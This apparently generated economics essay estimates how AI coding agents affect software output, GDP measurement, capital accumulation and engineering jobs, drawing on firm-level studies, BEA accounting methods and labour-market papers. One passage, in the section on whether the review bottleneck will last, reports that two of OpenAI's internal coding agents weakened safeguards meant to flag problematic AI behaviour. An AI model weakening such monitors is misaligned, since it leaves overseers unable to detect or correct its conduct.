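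App stores are a poor guide to GDP because they leave out most of the software that businesses pay for, such as hospital booking systems and banks' fraud checks. Usage data for that kind of software would be far more useful, but most of that data is private.

### Code review inside firms

Chen and Stratton studied software closer to that kind. They used records on 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track the work of their engineering teams.

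The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks, legal approval and small trials. Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares firms that had just adopted a tool with firms that had not yet adopted one. The method works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. That is plausible when a slow legal department delays adoption, but less so when a firm adopts AI early because it is already growing fast.

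AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose 12 percent, commits 9 percent and pull requests 5 percent, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tickets that teams closed, which happens only once the work is running in the live product. They also counted completed groups of tickets, which represent whole projects or features. Neither rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. So at most about half of the 23 percent rise in pull requests turned into finished work, and perhaps none of it did. They also used machine learning to estimate how long each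 ticket would take an engineer and found no change, which suggests that a gain was not hidden by tickets becoming larger.

They trace the loss from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Suppose a team reviews 100 pull requests a week and spends an hour on each. With agents it gets 123, and if each takes 10 percent longer to review (an invented figure), the team needs 135 hours. If it still has only 100 hours, it will review 91, fewer than before it had agents. To avoid that, it has to take engineers away from writing code or check the code less carefully.

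Chen and Stratton find much smaller gains in code than those on GitHub, where interactive agents alone doubled commits. The main reason is probably that they measure the effect on a whole firm after it adopts a tool, including engineers who rarely or never use it. The GitHub figures cover only people who chose to use the tools, and give a lot of weight to occasional developers. The average across a firm is closer to what is needed to estimate the effect on the whole economy, though it will rise as more engineers take up the tools.

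### Success varies by task

Both studies rely on data that end by early 2026, and the agents have improved since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes more recent use of coding agents by the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

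The differences between kinds of work are just as large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The second kind is much closer to ordinary software engineering, so an economist who applied the average success rate to engineers generally could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

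An agent's success rate is also higher than the share of time it saves, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and an engineer spends half an hour checking the agent's work and does the whole task herself if it failed. With a success rate of 79 percent, she saves 62 percent of her time on average. At 46 percent she saves 29 percent, and at 25 percent only 8 percent. If checking takes a full hour, using the agent with a 25 percent success rate takes longer on average than doing the task by hand. Slow review can therefore cancel the gains from better models, and faster review can raise productivity even if the models stay the same.

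The agents are expensive too. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, or 30 times the $20,000 per engineer in the previous section's example. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers would. But few other firms use agents this heavily, so a productivity figure from a laboratory that spends this much may not apply to a firm that spends a few thousand dollars per engineer.

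### Whether the bottleneck will last

People who think the bottleneck is temporary expect agents to take over review, testing and deployment, as they have taken over much of the coding. Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to deal with the bottlenecks, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school. Their data partly support this. Autocomplete only helped people write code, but autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72 percent, more than twice their effect on commits, because they prepare the pull requests themselves. The gains also grew as the models improved. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

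AI companies have since used AI for more of the steps in software work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline at the company, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure is not an independent measurement, because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

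Some evidence suggests that this speeds up the final product as well. The Rundown AI also reports that METR examined Anthropic's progress and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but its analysis had no comparison group, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to work with vaguer goals.

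Others think humans will still have to decide what to build and answer for it when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think AI won't replace software engineers. A hospital that asks for a faster booking system may need one with fewer steps, and someone has to notice that before any code is worth writing. If the system loses patients' records, the hospital will want a person or a company to hold responsible.

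OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement. Those OpenAI interviewed said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce some of the key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Deciding what to do may therefore be less likely to remain a human job than it seemed a year ago.

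Responsibility is a better argument for keeping people in the process. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A firm that lets agents write, review and deploy code with nobody checking could miss a change like that until it did damage. Having a second agent review the code would help, but less if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

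A person can keep the final decision on each release without slowing everything down. Output depends on how much human time each release takes. If an engineer has to read every line, releases can't grow much faster than the hours engineers have for reading. If she can trust the agents' tests and spends ten minutes on a decision that used to take a day, she is still responsible, but the bottleneck has mostly gone. How quickly that happens will probably depend on how serious mistakes would be. A phone game company can accept more risk than a maker of aircraft software, so the bottleneck may last for years in some industries after it has disappeared in others.

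The evidence so far suggests that the bottleneck is moving more than it is disappearing. Agents increase releases more than autocomplete did, but they also slowed review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. It would be a mistake to assume that the 30 percent gain in releases is permanent or that releases will soon catch up with the increase in code.

### Which measure to use for GDP

In principle, a GDP estimate should measure the software people use, weighted by its value to them. A program nobody runs doesn't help anyone produce anything, even if the national accounts record a firm's spending on it as investment. Lines of code and commits are the easiest measures to count but the least suitable. Time per task works only if it covers an engineer's whole job and she spends the time she saves on something equally valuable.

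Good data on software use exist only for app stores, so the best practical measure of output is finished software, counted as either releases or closed tickets. This measure also suits an estimate that accounts separately for how widely firms adopt new software, because starting from software use would subtract unadopted programs twice.

Measured by finished software, agents raised output by roughly zero to 12 percent in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, and autocomplete and agents together raised it by about 30 percent among developers on GitHub. With the 2 percent weight used earlier, a 12 percent gain would add about 0.2 percent to GDP, less than half of what a 30 percent gain would add. The estimate for the firms is probably closer to the average for commercial software in the period it covers, because it includes engineers who hardly used the tools. Neither estimate covers the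 models released since the spring of 2026, so both are likely to be too low for the end of 2026.

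## How cheaper software reaches the rest of the economy

A hospital that installs a better scheduling system this year will probably still be using it in five years. The GDP calculation so far leaves this out, because Hulten's theorem holds the economy's stock of capital fixed. If software gets cheaper, firms will build up more of it, and the long-run effect on GDP can be more than twice the immediate one.

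### Investment or current input

In *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, counts three kinds of software as investment: standard packages, custom programs from software companies, and own-account software, which organizations produce for their own use, provided it is new or significantly improved. It treats maintenance of existing programs as a current expense, like electricity. The same rules apply to for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, because private investment includes spending by nonprofit institutions, according to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021).

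The way a hospital pays for its scheduling system does matter, as the table shows.

| How the hospital gets the system | Treatment | Value in the accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own engineers write it | Investment | Estimated cost of writing it |
| It buys a custom or standard program | Investment | Based on the seller's receipts |
| It pays a cloud service for each use | Current input | Part of the cost of treating patients |

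The last row is a growing problem for statisticians. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out that pay-per-use access to AI models counts as a current input even if a firm uses it to build something lasting. If the hospital's engineers spend $100,000 on AI while writing the scheduling system, that money is economically part of the investment, but the accounts probably won't count it as such. New international rules from 2025 treat software licences of a year or more as assets even when the software runs in the cloud, but they do not solve the problem of pay-per-use AI.

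Measured growth depends on what counts as investment and what counts as a current input. The new rules also require data that organisations collect for their own use to be counted as investment. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimated that this change would have raised measured US growth by 0.07 percentage point a year from 2002 to 2024.

### From engineers' wages to appointments

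Suppose the hospital employs ten software engineers at an average salary of $150,000, and they spend half their time writing the scheduling system. Nobody sells the system, so it has no price, and statisticians have to value it by what it cost. Santiago Calderón sets out the method, which BEA uses for both data and own-account software:

investment = employees × average pay × share of time spent building × adjustment for other costs

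The adjustment covers costs such as computers and services from outside firms. If it is 1.6 (an invented figure), the hospital has invested 10 × $150,000 × 0.5 × 1.6 = $1.2 million. GDP includes this amount in the year the engineers do the work, before the system schedules any patients.

The hospital offers 100,000 appointments a year, and 5,000 of them go unused because patients cancel. If the new system fills a fifth of the gaps, the hospital treats 1,000 more patients with the same doctors and scanners. Its output and labour productivity both rise by about 1 percent.

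Economists can't trace this for every program in the country. They use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among the inputs that produced it:

contribution to growth = software capital's share of income × growth of software capital

If software capital earns 3 percent of income and the stock of software grows by 10 percent, software adds 0.3 percentage points to growth. Economists explain labour productivity using the growth of software per hour worked, which is a form of capital deepening.

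The share of income is an estimate because the hospital doesn't pay itself rent for its own system. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes that the services capital provides usually can't be measured directly, since companies own most of the capital they use. Statisticians therefore estimate what the rent would be, including enough to cover the software going out of date. If the extra appointments are worth more than the estimated rent, the difference counts as a rise in the hospital's TFP in growth accounting.

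### Why the effect grows over time

The following illustration assumes that AI raises productivity in software production by 30 percent. Software capital earns 3 percent of income, all capital together earns 40 percent, and labour the other 60 percent. Software production also makes up 3 percent of GDP.

At first, the same people and equipment produce 30 percent more software. This raises GDP by 0.03 × ln(1.3), or 0.8 percent. The calculation is the same as the earlier static one, but with a weight of 3 percent.

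Over the next few years, the extra software accumulates. The hospital adds a system that it couldn't have afforded before for its operating theatres. When the country's stock of software is 30 percent larger, the growth-accounting formula gives another 0.03 × ln(1.3), or 0.8 percent.

An economy that produces more can also afford more capital of every kind. The hospital is treating more patients, so it buys another scanner. If all capital grows by 0.8 percent and earns 40 percent of income, output rises by a further 0.3 percent. That pays for still more capital, which adds 0.1 percent, and so on. The gains from accumulation add up to:

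0.03/0.60 × ln(1.3) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percent

GDP ends up about 2.1 percent higher, including the initial 0.8 percent. Only the remaining 1.3 percent is a gain in what people can consume. The 0.8 percent is extra software that firms produce each year, and in the long run they need it to replace outdated programs.

The real shares may be higher. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) uses BLS data to estimate that software capital earned 6.9 percent of income in US business outside farming from 2017 to 2024. This includes software research and development (R&D), such as creating a program that a company will sell copies of, which BEA counts as R&D rather than software. The capital that BEA does count as software earned about half of the total, or roughly 3.5 percent of income.

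A 30 percent gain for engineers applies only to the engineering part of software's cost. The table shows the results if engineering is all of that cost or half of it, where half is a guess. Both cases use two assumptions from Bontadini and colleagues: labour's share is 60 percent, and software's share of production equals its share of income.

| Software capital's share of income | Engineering's share of software's cost | Immediate rise in GDP | Later rise from accumulation | Total |
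| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | All | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 3.5% | All | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 3.5% | Half | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 6.9% | All | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 6.9% | Half | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

If engineering is half of the cost and the 30 percent gain in releases on GitHub applies to all software, the total is between 1.2 and 2.4 percent. With the 12 percent upper limit from Chen and Stratton's study of firms instead, the range is 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

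A country that imports all its software gets only the gain from accumulation, a little over 60 percent of the total. Its hospitals still benefit from cheaper systems, but the extra software counts towards another country's GDP.

The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. In their 2026 draft, Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.39 between software and all other inputs, using data on nine industries in twelve countries. With that figure, the 2.1 percent in the first row falls to about 1.5 percent. Their estimate may be too low, because the data leave out cloud software. The estimate also reflects price changes before 2020, when software did different things.

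The formula also doesn't show how long the gain takes to arrive. Software goes out of date quickly, so firms could replace most of their stock within several years. The last part of the gain will arrive slowly because assets such as hospital buildings last for decades.

### Software in the productivity statistics

Bontadini and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to the past. They separate software-producing industries from the rest of the economy and calculate two effects. The production effect is TFP growth in the software industries times their share of the economy. The use effect is the growth-accounting formula applied to software used across the whole economy, including in the software industries.

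From 2017 to 2024, the software industries made up 6.3 percent of US business outside farming, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year. This production effect added about 0.37 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth. Software capital per hour worked grew by nearly 10 percent a year and earned 6.9 percent of income, so the use effect added another 0.67 point. Together, the two effects account for about 1 point, half of the 2 percent average annual growth in labour productivity. From 2012 to 2017, software contributed 0.4 point of the 0.8 percent annual growth.

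These shares are high by historical standards. Bontadini and colleagues compare software with steam power, which accounted for only 0.1 percent of income between 1760 and 1800. Steam technology was improving by about 3 percent a year, but it added only 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth because so little of the economy used it. Software is already widely used, so it doesn't need decades of adoption to become important.

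The finding that software supplied half of productivity growth depends on what counts as software. About half of the use effect comes from software R&D, whose value the researchers had to estimate from business surveys. Without it, software's contribution would be about 0.7 point, or roughly a third of productivity growth. Because of limits in the official data, they also had to include newspaper publishers among the software industries and leave out most own-account software, which is about a fifth of all software investment. They expect these two errors to offset each other, but checking this would require better data.

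The use effect was also concentrated, with about a third of it coming from software companies' own use of software. Outside the software industries, the share of income going to software and other digital capital rose only modestly, according to the 2026 draft. Including what other firms pay for cloud services raises that share appreciably, so hospitals and shops may be using more software than the official capital figures show.

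Official investment data show a similar pattern. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026), a BLS article from May, compares 2019 to 2024 with 2007 to 2019. Business investment grew faster in the later period, although growth in equipment investment slowed. Investment in intellectual property rose substantially, and its software component grew faster than both R&D and artistic works. In 2022, publishing industries, which include software publishers, more than doubled their investment in standard and own-account software.

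### How much of this is AI

Maharaj and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth in software investment from 2021 to 2024 may be one sign of businesses using more AI. But BLS counts AI only as part of software, so its figures don't distinguish an AI system from a payroll program. The doubling in publishing also came too early to be much of a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022.

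Bontadini and colleagues go further and treat the production and use of software as a reflection of AI's effect. They argue that AI can already be seen in US productivity statistics, though they say more research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. They date the start of the acceleration to 2017, when researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But most of the software that firms added over the next five years had nothing to do with language models.

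Software's whole contribution of 1 point a year is therefore far too much to credit to AI. The increase in that contribution, from 0.4 to 1.0 point, is a better starting point, but it also includes the growth of cloud computing and the software that firms bought for remote work during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues also judge that the productivity pickup began for reasons that predate generative AI, which is another reason not to credit AI with most of the increase.

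The part that comes from engineers using AI to make software must be even smaller. Until the end of 2024, the main AI coding tool was autocomplete, which raised releases by about 10 percent among GitHub developers who adopted it. If half of all engineers were using it by then and each produced 10 percent more, software output would be 5 percent higher, or about 0.7 percent a year over the seven years. That is an eighth of the 5.6 percent annual TFP growth in the software industries. Using the shares above, the production and use effects of autocomplete would come to at most about 0.1 point a year, out of software's 1 point.

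This matters for the paper's forecast as well. Software's lead over the rest of the economy in TFP growth widened from 2.1 points a year before 2017 to 4.7 points afterwards. The researchers attribute the difference of 2.6 points to generative AI and assume that AI will give a lead of about 2.5 points a year to the production of software, R&D, designs, marketing and similar assets. If these make up 15 percent of the economy, labour productivity grows faster by:

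0.15 × 2.5 + 0.15/0.60 × 2.5 = 1 percentage point a year

This is their central estimate for the United States. For Europe, they assume a smaller share and a lead of only 1 point, and get about 0.3 point a year. With a share of 5 percent, which is closer to software alone, a lead of 2.5 points would add 0.33 point.

The formula is the same as in the illustration, but the gain now repeats every year instead of happening once. A lead of 2.5 points a year takes more than ten years to add up to a 30 percent gain. The forecast could still be right, or too low, because coding agents have improved a great deal since 2024. But the record from 2017 to 2024 is weak evidence for the forecast, since generative AI can explain little of the 2.6 points.

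### When a gain looks like lower spending

All these figures rely on official estimates of the software that firms produce, and faster engineering could make those estimates less accurate. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of the hospital's engineers, so that five can write a system that would have taken ten. Under BEA's method, the hospital's measured investment would fall from $1.2 million to $600,000, even though it gets just as much software.

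If statisticians knew that the cost of writing software had halved, they would divide the lower spending by the lower price and correctly find that the quantity hadn't changed. But BEA adjusts spending on own-account software with its price index for custom software, which is a weighted average of the price of standard packages and the cost of inputs, including programmers' pay. If pay stays the same, the input part won't fall unless BEA adjusts it for productivity, and an adjustment based on past trends would miss a sudden improvement.

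For example, if the two parts have equal weights and standard packages get 10 percent cheaper, the index falls by 5 percent. Dividing $600,000 by 0.95 gives about $630,000, so the hospital appears to have cut its software investment almost in half.

The five other engineers might move to a bank and write software there. BEA would then record $600,000 of investment at the hospital and $600,000 at the bank, the same total as before. The country would get twice as much software from the same ten people, but the measured amount would not change with an index based on their pay. The same would be true if the hospital kept all ten and wrote two systems.

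Some of BEA's shortcuts add to the problem. It assumes that programmers spend half their time on new or improved software, so its estimate won't change if AI takes over maintenance and they spend more time building. It estimates the cost of other inputs from their past relationship to pay, mostly using a census taken every five years. A hospital that replaces two engineers with AI subscriptions may therefore appear to have cut spending on both pay and other inputs. For the latest quarters, BEA extrapolates own-account software from employment in four computer-related industries. If software companies lay off engineers because of AI, the first estimates of software investment at hospitals and banks will fall too.

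Statistics that miss some software investment can still capture part of the gain from it. If the scheduling system fills 1,000 more appointments, those appointments count in the hospital's output. Because the extra software isn't measured, the extra output appears in growth accounting as a rise in the hospital's TFP. The statistics are therefore more likely to miss the gain from producing extra software than the later gain from using it, although they may attribute that later gain to better hospital management.

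### How large the error could be

Prices for software that firms buy are more reliable, because BEA starts from actual prices and adjusts them for quality. AI makes the adjustment difficult. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of a personal subscription to Microsoft 365, which cost $70 a year from 2017. Since January 2025, a version with AI features has cost $30 more. If statisticians treat the two versions as the same product, the price has risen by 43 percent. If the AI features are worth $30, the quality-adjusted price hasn't changed, and if they are worth more, it has fallen. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen recently and that added AI features may be part of the reason.

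Nobody seems to have measured this error for software in general, but there are estimates for AI models. In the 2026 draft, Bontadini and colleagues collected prices for 21 model releases from March 2023 to March 2026. The price of processing a given amount of text fell by 24.5 percent a year, or by 38.5 percent after they adjusted for the models' capability. An index that ignored capability would therefore understate the annual fall by 14 percentage points.

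The 14-point gap is uncertain. The researchers had only three years of data, and the margin of error for the adjusted figure runs from a 14 percent fall to a 56 percent fall. Their adjustment divides each price by the model's score on a capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 on that index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. If scores rose at that pace, the gap would be about 9 points, so 14 looks too high for the method they describe. The method is also somewhat arbitrary, since a model that scores 15 percent higher may be far more than 15 percent more useful to an engineer.

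*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, gives a much larger estimate. It estimates that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year and quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. At those rates, spending rises to about 2.4 times its level a year earlier and output to about 21 times, so the price of a unit of output falls by almost 90 percent a year. The paper bases its quality adjustment partly on the cost of a fixed level of performance, which falls very fast as older abilities become cheap, whereas Bontadini and colleagues follow the leading models, whose makers can charge more.

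The effect on GDP depends on how much of the economy has mismeasured prices. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI made up 17 percent of the world software market in 2025. If software is about 4 percent of GDP and statisticians understate the fall in AI prices by 14 points a year, they will understate GDP growth by 0.04 × 0.17 × 14, or about 0.1 percentage point a year. Autocomplete could have added no more than that before 2025. Price falls like those in *Measuring the AI Economy* would make the error many times larger.

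Either figure probably overstates the problem for total GDP, because firms buy most access to AI models as a current input. If statisticians miss a fall in the price of such an input, they will credit too little growth to the AI company and too much to a hospital that uses its model, but the total will be about right. The error in own-account software, which firms write for themselves, does affect total GDP, and it will grow if more firms use AI to write programs they used to buy.

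## Whether demand for software and engineers grows as costs fall

When software gets cheaper, firms may spend more on it or less, depending on the price elasticity of demand. This is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a country has 2 million software engineers who each earn $150,000 a year, and their pay is the only cost of software. AI doubles what they produce, and the price of software halves.

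If buyers want 50 percent more software at half the price, spending falls by a quarter, from $300 billion to $225 billion, and firms need only 1.5 million engineers. If buyers want three times as much, spending rises by half, to $450 billion, and firms need 3 million engineers. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, at which buyers want exactly twice as much and spending and jobs stay the same.

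GDP rises in both cases. The old amount of software now takes 1 million engineers, which frees another million whose work is worth $150 billion a year. If demand rises by 50 percent, half of them write extra software and half do other work. If it triples, they all write extra software and a million people from other jobs join them. Either way, the country gains at least $150 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. It gains more when demand triples, because many buyers would have paid more than the new price for the extra software. If demand rises evenly as the price falls, the gain is about $190 billion with 50 percent more software and $300 billion with triple the software.

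These gains take time if people are slow to change jobs. If the 500,000 engineers who leave software are unemployed for a year, the country loses $75 billion of that year's gain. If they find jobs that pay a fifth less, the country loses $15 billion a year for as long as they stay in those jobs. If demand triples, the delay comes from training a million new engineers.

### How strongly buyers respond

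The estimate by Bontadini and colleagues of how easily software replaces other inputs, 0.39, also gives a rough price elasticity. The two numbers are close when software is a small part of a firm's costs, because cheaper software then has little effect on how much the firm produces overall. If software's price falls in line with engineers' productivity, the number of engineers that firms need changes as follows:

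jobs after the gain / jobs before = A^(price elasticity − 1)

As before, A is output per engineer relative to its old level. The table uses the 12 and 30 percent gains from earlier sections, as well as a doubling of output per engineer. The elasticity of 1.5 is only an illustration of strong demand.

| Rise in output per engineer | Change in jobs, elasticity 0.39 | Change in jobs, elasticity 1 | Change in jobs, elasticity 1.5 |
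| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | −7% | 0 | +6% |
| 30% | −15% | 0 | +14% |
| 100% | −34% | 0 | +41% |

The history of the profession seems to point to an elasticity above one. In the TPRI report *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) finds that real software output per developer rose 150 percent from 2003 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so the number of developers also rose. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year until 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, though three years is a short period. Bessen concludes that demand is elastic enough for AI to keep creating jobs.

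That doesn't follow directly, because firms also buy more software when the economy grows or when new products like the smartphone appear. With an elasticity of 0.39, a price fall of 4 percent a year would add only about 1.6 percent a year to the amount of software bought, and other causes would have to explain the rest of the growth. Bessen treats new and better products as part of the response to higher productivity. That is reasonable over two decades, but it is little help in predicting the next three years. Bessen also finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would have a different effect from earlier gains. At the average pace since 2003, a 50 percent gain took almost ten years. If AI produces that gain in three, buyers will have much less time to find uses for the extra software.

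Demand can also stop growing as prices fall. Bessen describes how machines removed most of the labour needed to make cloth in the 19th century, but cheaper cloth raised demand so much that textile employment kept growing. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer brought in many new buyers.

### Unmet demand and the costs that remain

People who expect strong demand point to software that used to be too expensive to build. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that the economic question is shifting from whether a program is technically possible to what else is worth writing one for. It leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall.

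Suppose a town council issues building permits on paper, and a permit program would save it $80,000 of staff time over five years. Writing the program would cost $50,000, and checking it, moving the old records, hosting it and repairing it would cost another $55,000. The total of $105,000 exceeds the savings, so the council keeps using paper. If AI cuts the cost of writing the program to $10,000, the total falls to $65,000 and the council goes ahead. Small firms must have many similar cases, but nobody seems to have counted them.

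The same example shows why demand may grow less than expected. The cost of writing the program fell by 80 percent, but the total cost fell by only 38 percent. If the other costs had been $75,000, the council would still be using paper. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) set out these costs in *The Customer Is the Builder* for organisations that build their own software with coding agents, and add the expected cost of failures. They consider it an open question whether better agents also reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

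These other costs also raise the elasticity of demand needed to protect jobs. If engineers are half of software's cost and the other half stays the same, doubling their productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. Software purchases would still have to double to keep every engineer busy, which would take an elasticity of about 2.4.

Users' attention is another limit, at least for consumer apps, where more apps have not led to more use. Narayanan and Kapoor think business software has more room to grow because it can take over processes that people now do by hand. They contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so mechanisation destroyed farm jobs, but a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. This shows that demand for software has grown enormously, but each additional line may still be worth very little.

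Some of the software that firms build also replaces software they would have bought. Malo and colleagues report a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't establish how much money that involved, and purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment. A firm that builds its own project board instead of subscribing to one adds to the number of programs in the country, but may not add to the amount of useful software.

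Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software but fewer developers, because restaurant owners and teachers will make their own programs instead of hiring someone. (The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used.) Narayanan and Kapoor consider Schmidt's prediction unlikely because they think ordinary users lack the judgement to make good decisions and answer for the results. Earlier programming languages such as COBOL raised the same hope. Both views could be partly right, because a restaurant's booking list needs much less judgement than a bank's payment system.

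### Coders after ChatGPT

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, gives the most careful estimate for US coders as a group. It uses a monthly household survey and official ratings of how much programming each occupation requires. The group includes software developers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists, and makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment.

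Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. The slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders, since 2022 also brought higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in online services. So Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. For example, if 40 percent of coders work in industries growing by 5 percent and the rest in industries growing by 1 percent, coder employment would grow by 2.6 percent under this assumption. If it actually doesn't grow at all, the whole 2.6-point gap is specific to coders.

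Relative to the counterfactual, annual growth in coder employment was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT than before, which comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who might otherwise have been coders would have found other work, some of it in occupations that now use coding skills.

Some evidence supports the estimate. Occupations with little exposure to AI showed no consistent slowdown, and the gap for coders widened mainly from mid-2024, when AI tools had improved. But when Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance. A 2022 tax change also made software development more expensive, and firms may have stopped hiring because they expected gains from AI that had not yet arrived.

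The counterfactual also can't show whether demand for software is elastic. If cheaper software lets a software company double its sales and its whole workforce, the counterfactual rises too. Crane and Soto can therefore detect firms using fewer coders relative to other staff, but not the jobs created when those firms grow. Total coder employment is more useful for measuring those jobs, and it was still rising at about the same rate as private employment overall.

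Other counts show growth. Bessen's count of developers grew by more than 5 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, and Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, notes that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. Lemire's comparison begins before the hiring boom ended, so some of the rise came before ChatGPT. The trend also depends on job title, because the number of people called programmers has fallen for decades while the number of developers has risen. The number of developers is also uncertain. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1.69 million for 2024, far below Bessen's 2.5 million for early 2026. Using the lower number would make engineers' weight in GDP about a third smaller than in the earlier calculations.

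### Fewer openings for beginners

The totals combine age groups whose employment has changed very differently. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11 percent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and rose 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

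The 19 percent figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, and the pattern holds when computer jobs are excluded. For software developers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9. The smaller gap may mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates, or that AI affects them because it is good at what universities teach.

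Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, have better evidence that AI is a cause. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub, which also sells the AI assistant Copilot. Firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring more workers, so they had to separate Copilot's effect from a firm's own reasons for wanting it. They did this by comparing firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review earlier with those reviewed later. Firms were more likely to buy Copilot when their contracts came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed.

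Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, it cut technical hiring by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 to 39 people a quarter. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Firms didn't lay off more people, and their total technical workforce stayed about the same size, since 16 fewer hires a quarter is very little in a firm with 8,000 employees.

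If cheaper coding had led these firms to start many new projects, they might have hired more engineers. In the first year, at least, any such growth was too small to offset the work Copilot saved. Demand may respond more strongly later, because new products take time to develop. The data end in June 2025, so they provide little evidence about coding agents, and they don't show whether smaller firms hired the people these firms turned away.

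Copilot explains only part of the fall in technical hiring, because monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought it, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of the workforce between January 2022 and December 2024.

### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to stay strong. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. AI has mainly sped up execution. As AI becomes able to make a decision, a firm's competitors can use it for that decision too, so the firm has to compete on harder decisions that still need people. In delivery, the law can require people to stay accountable however good AI becomes.

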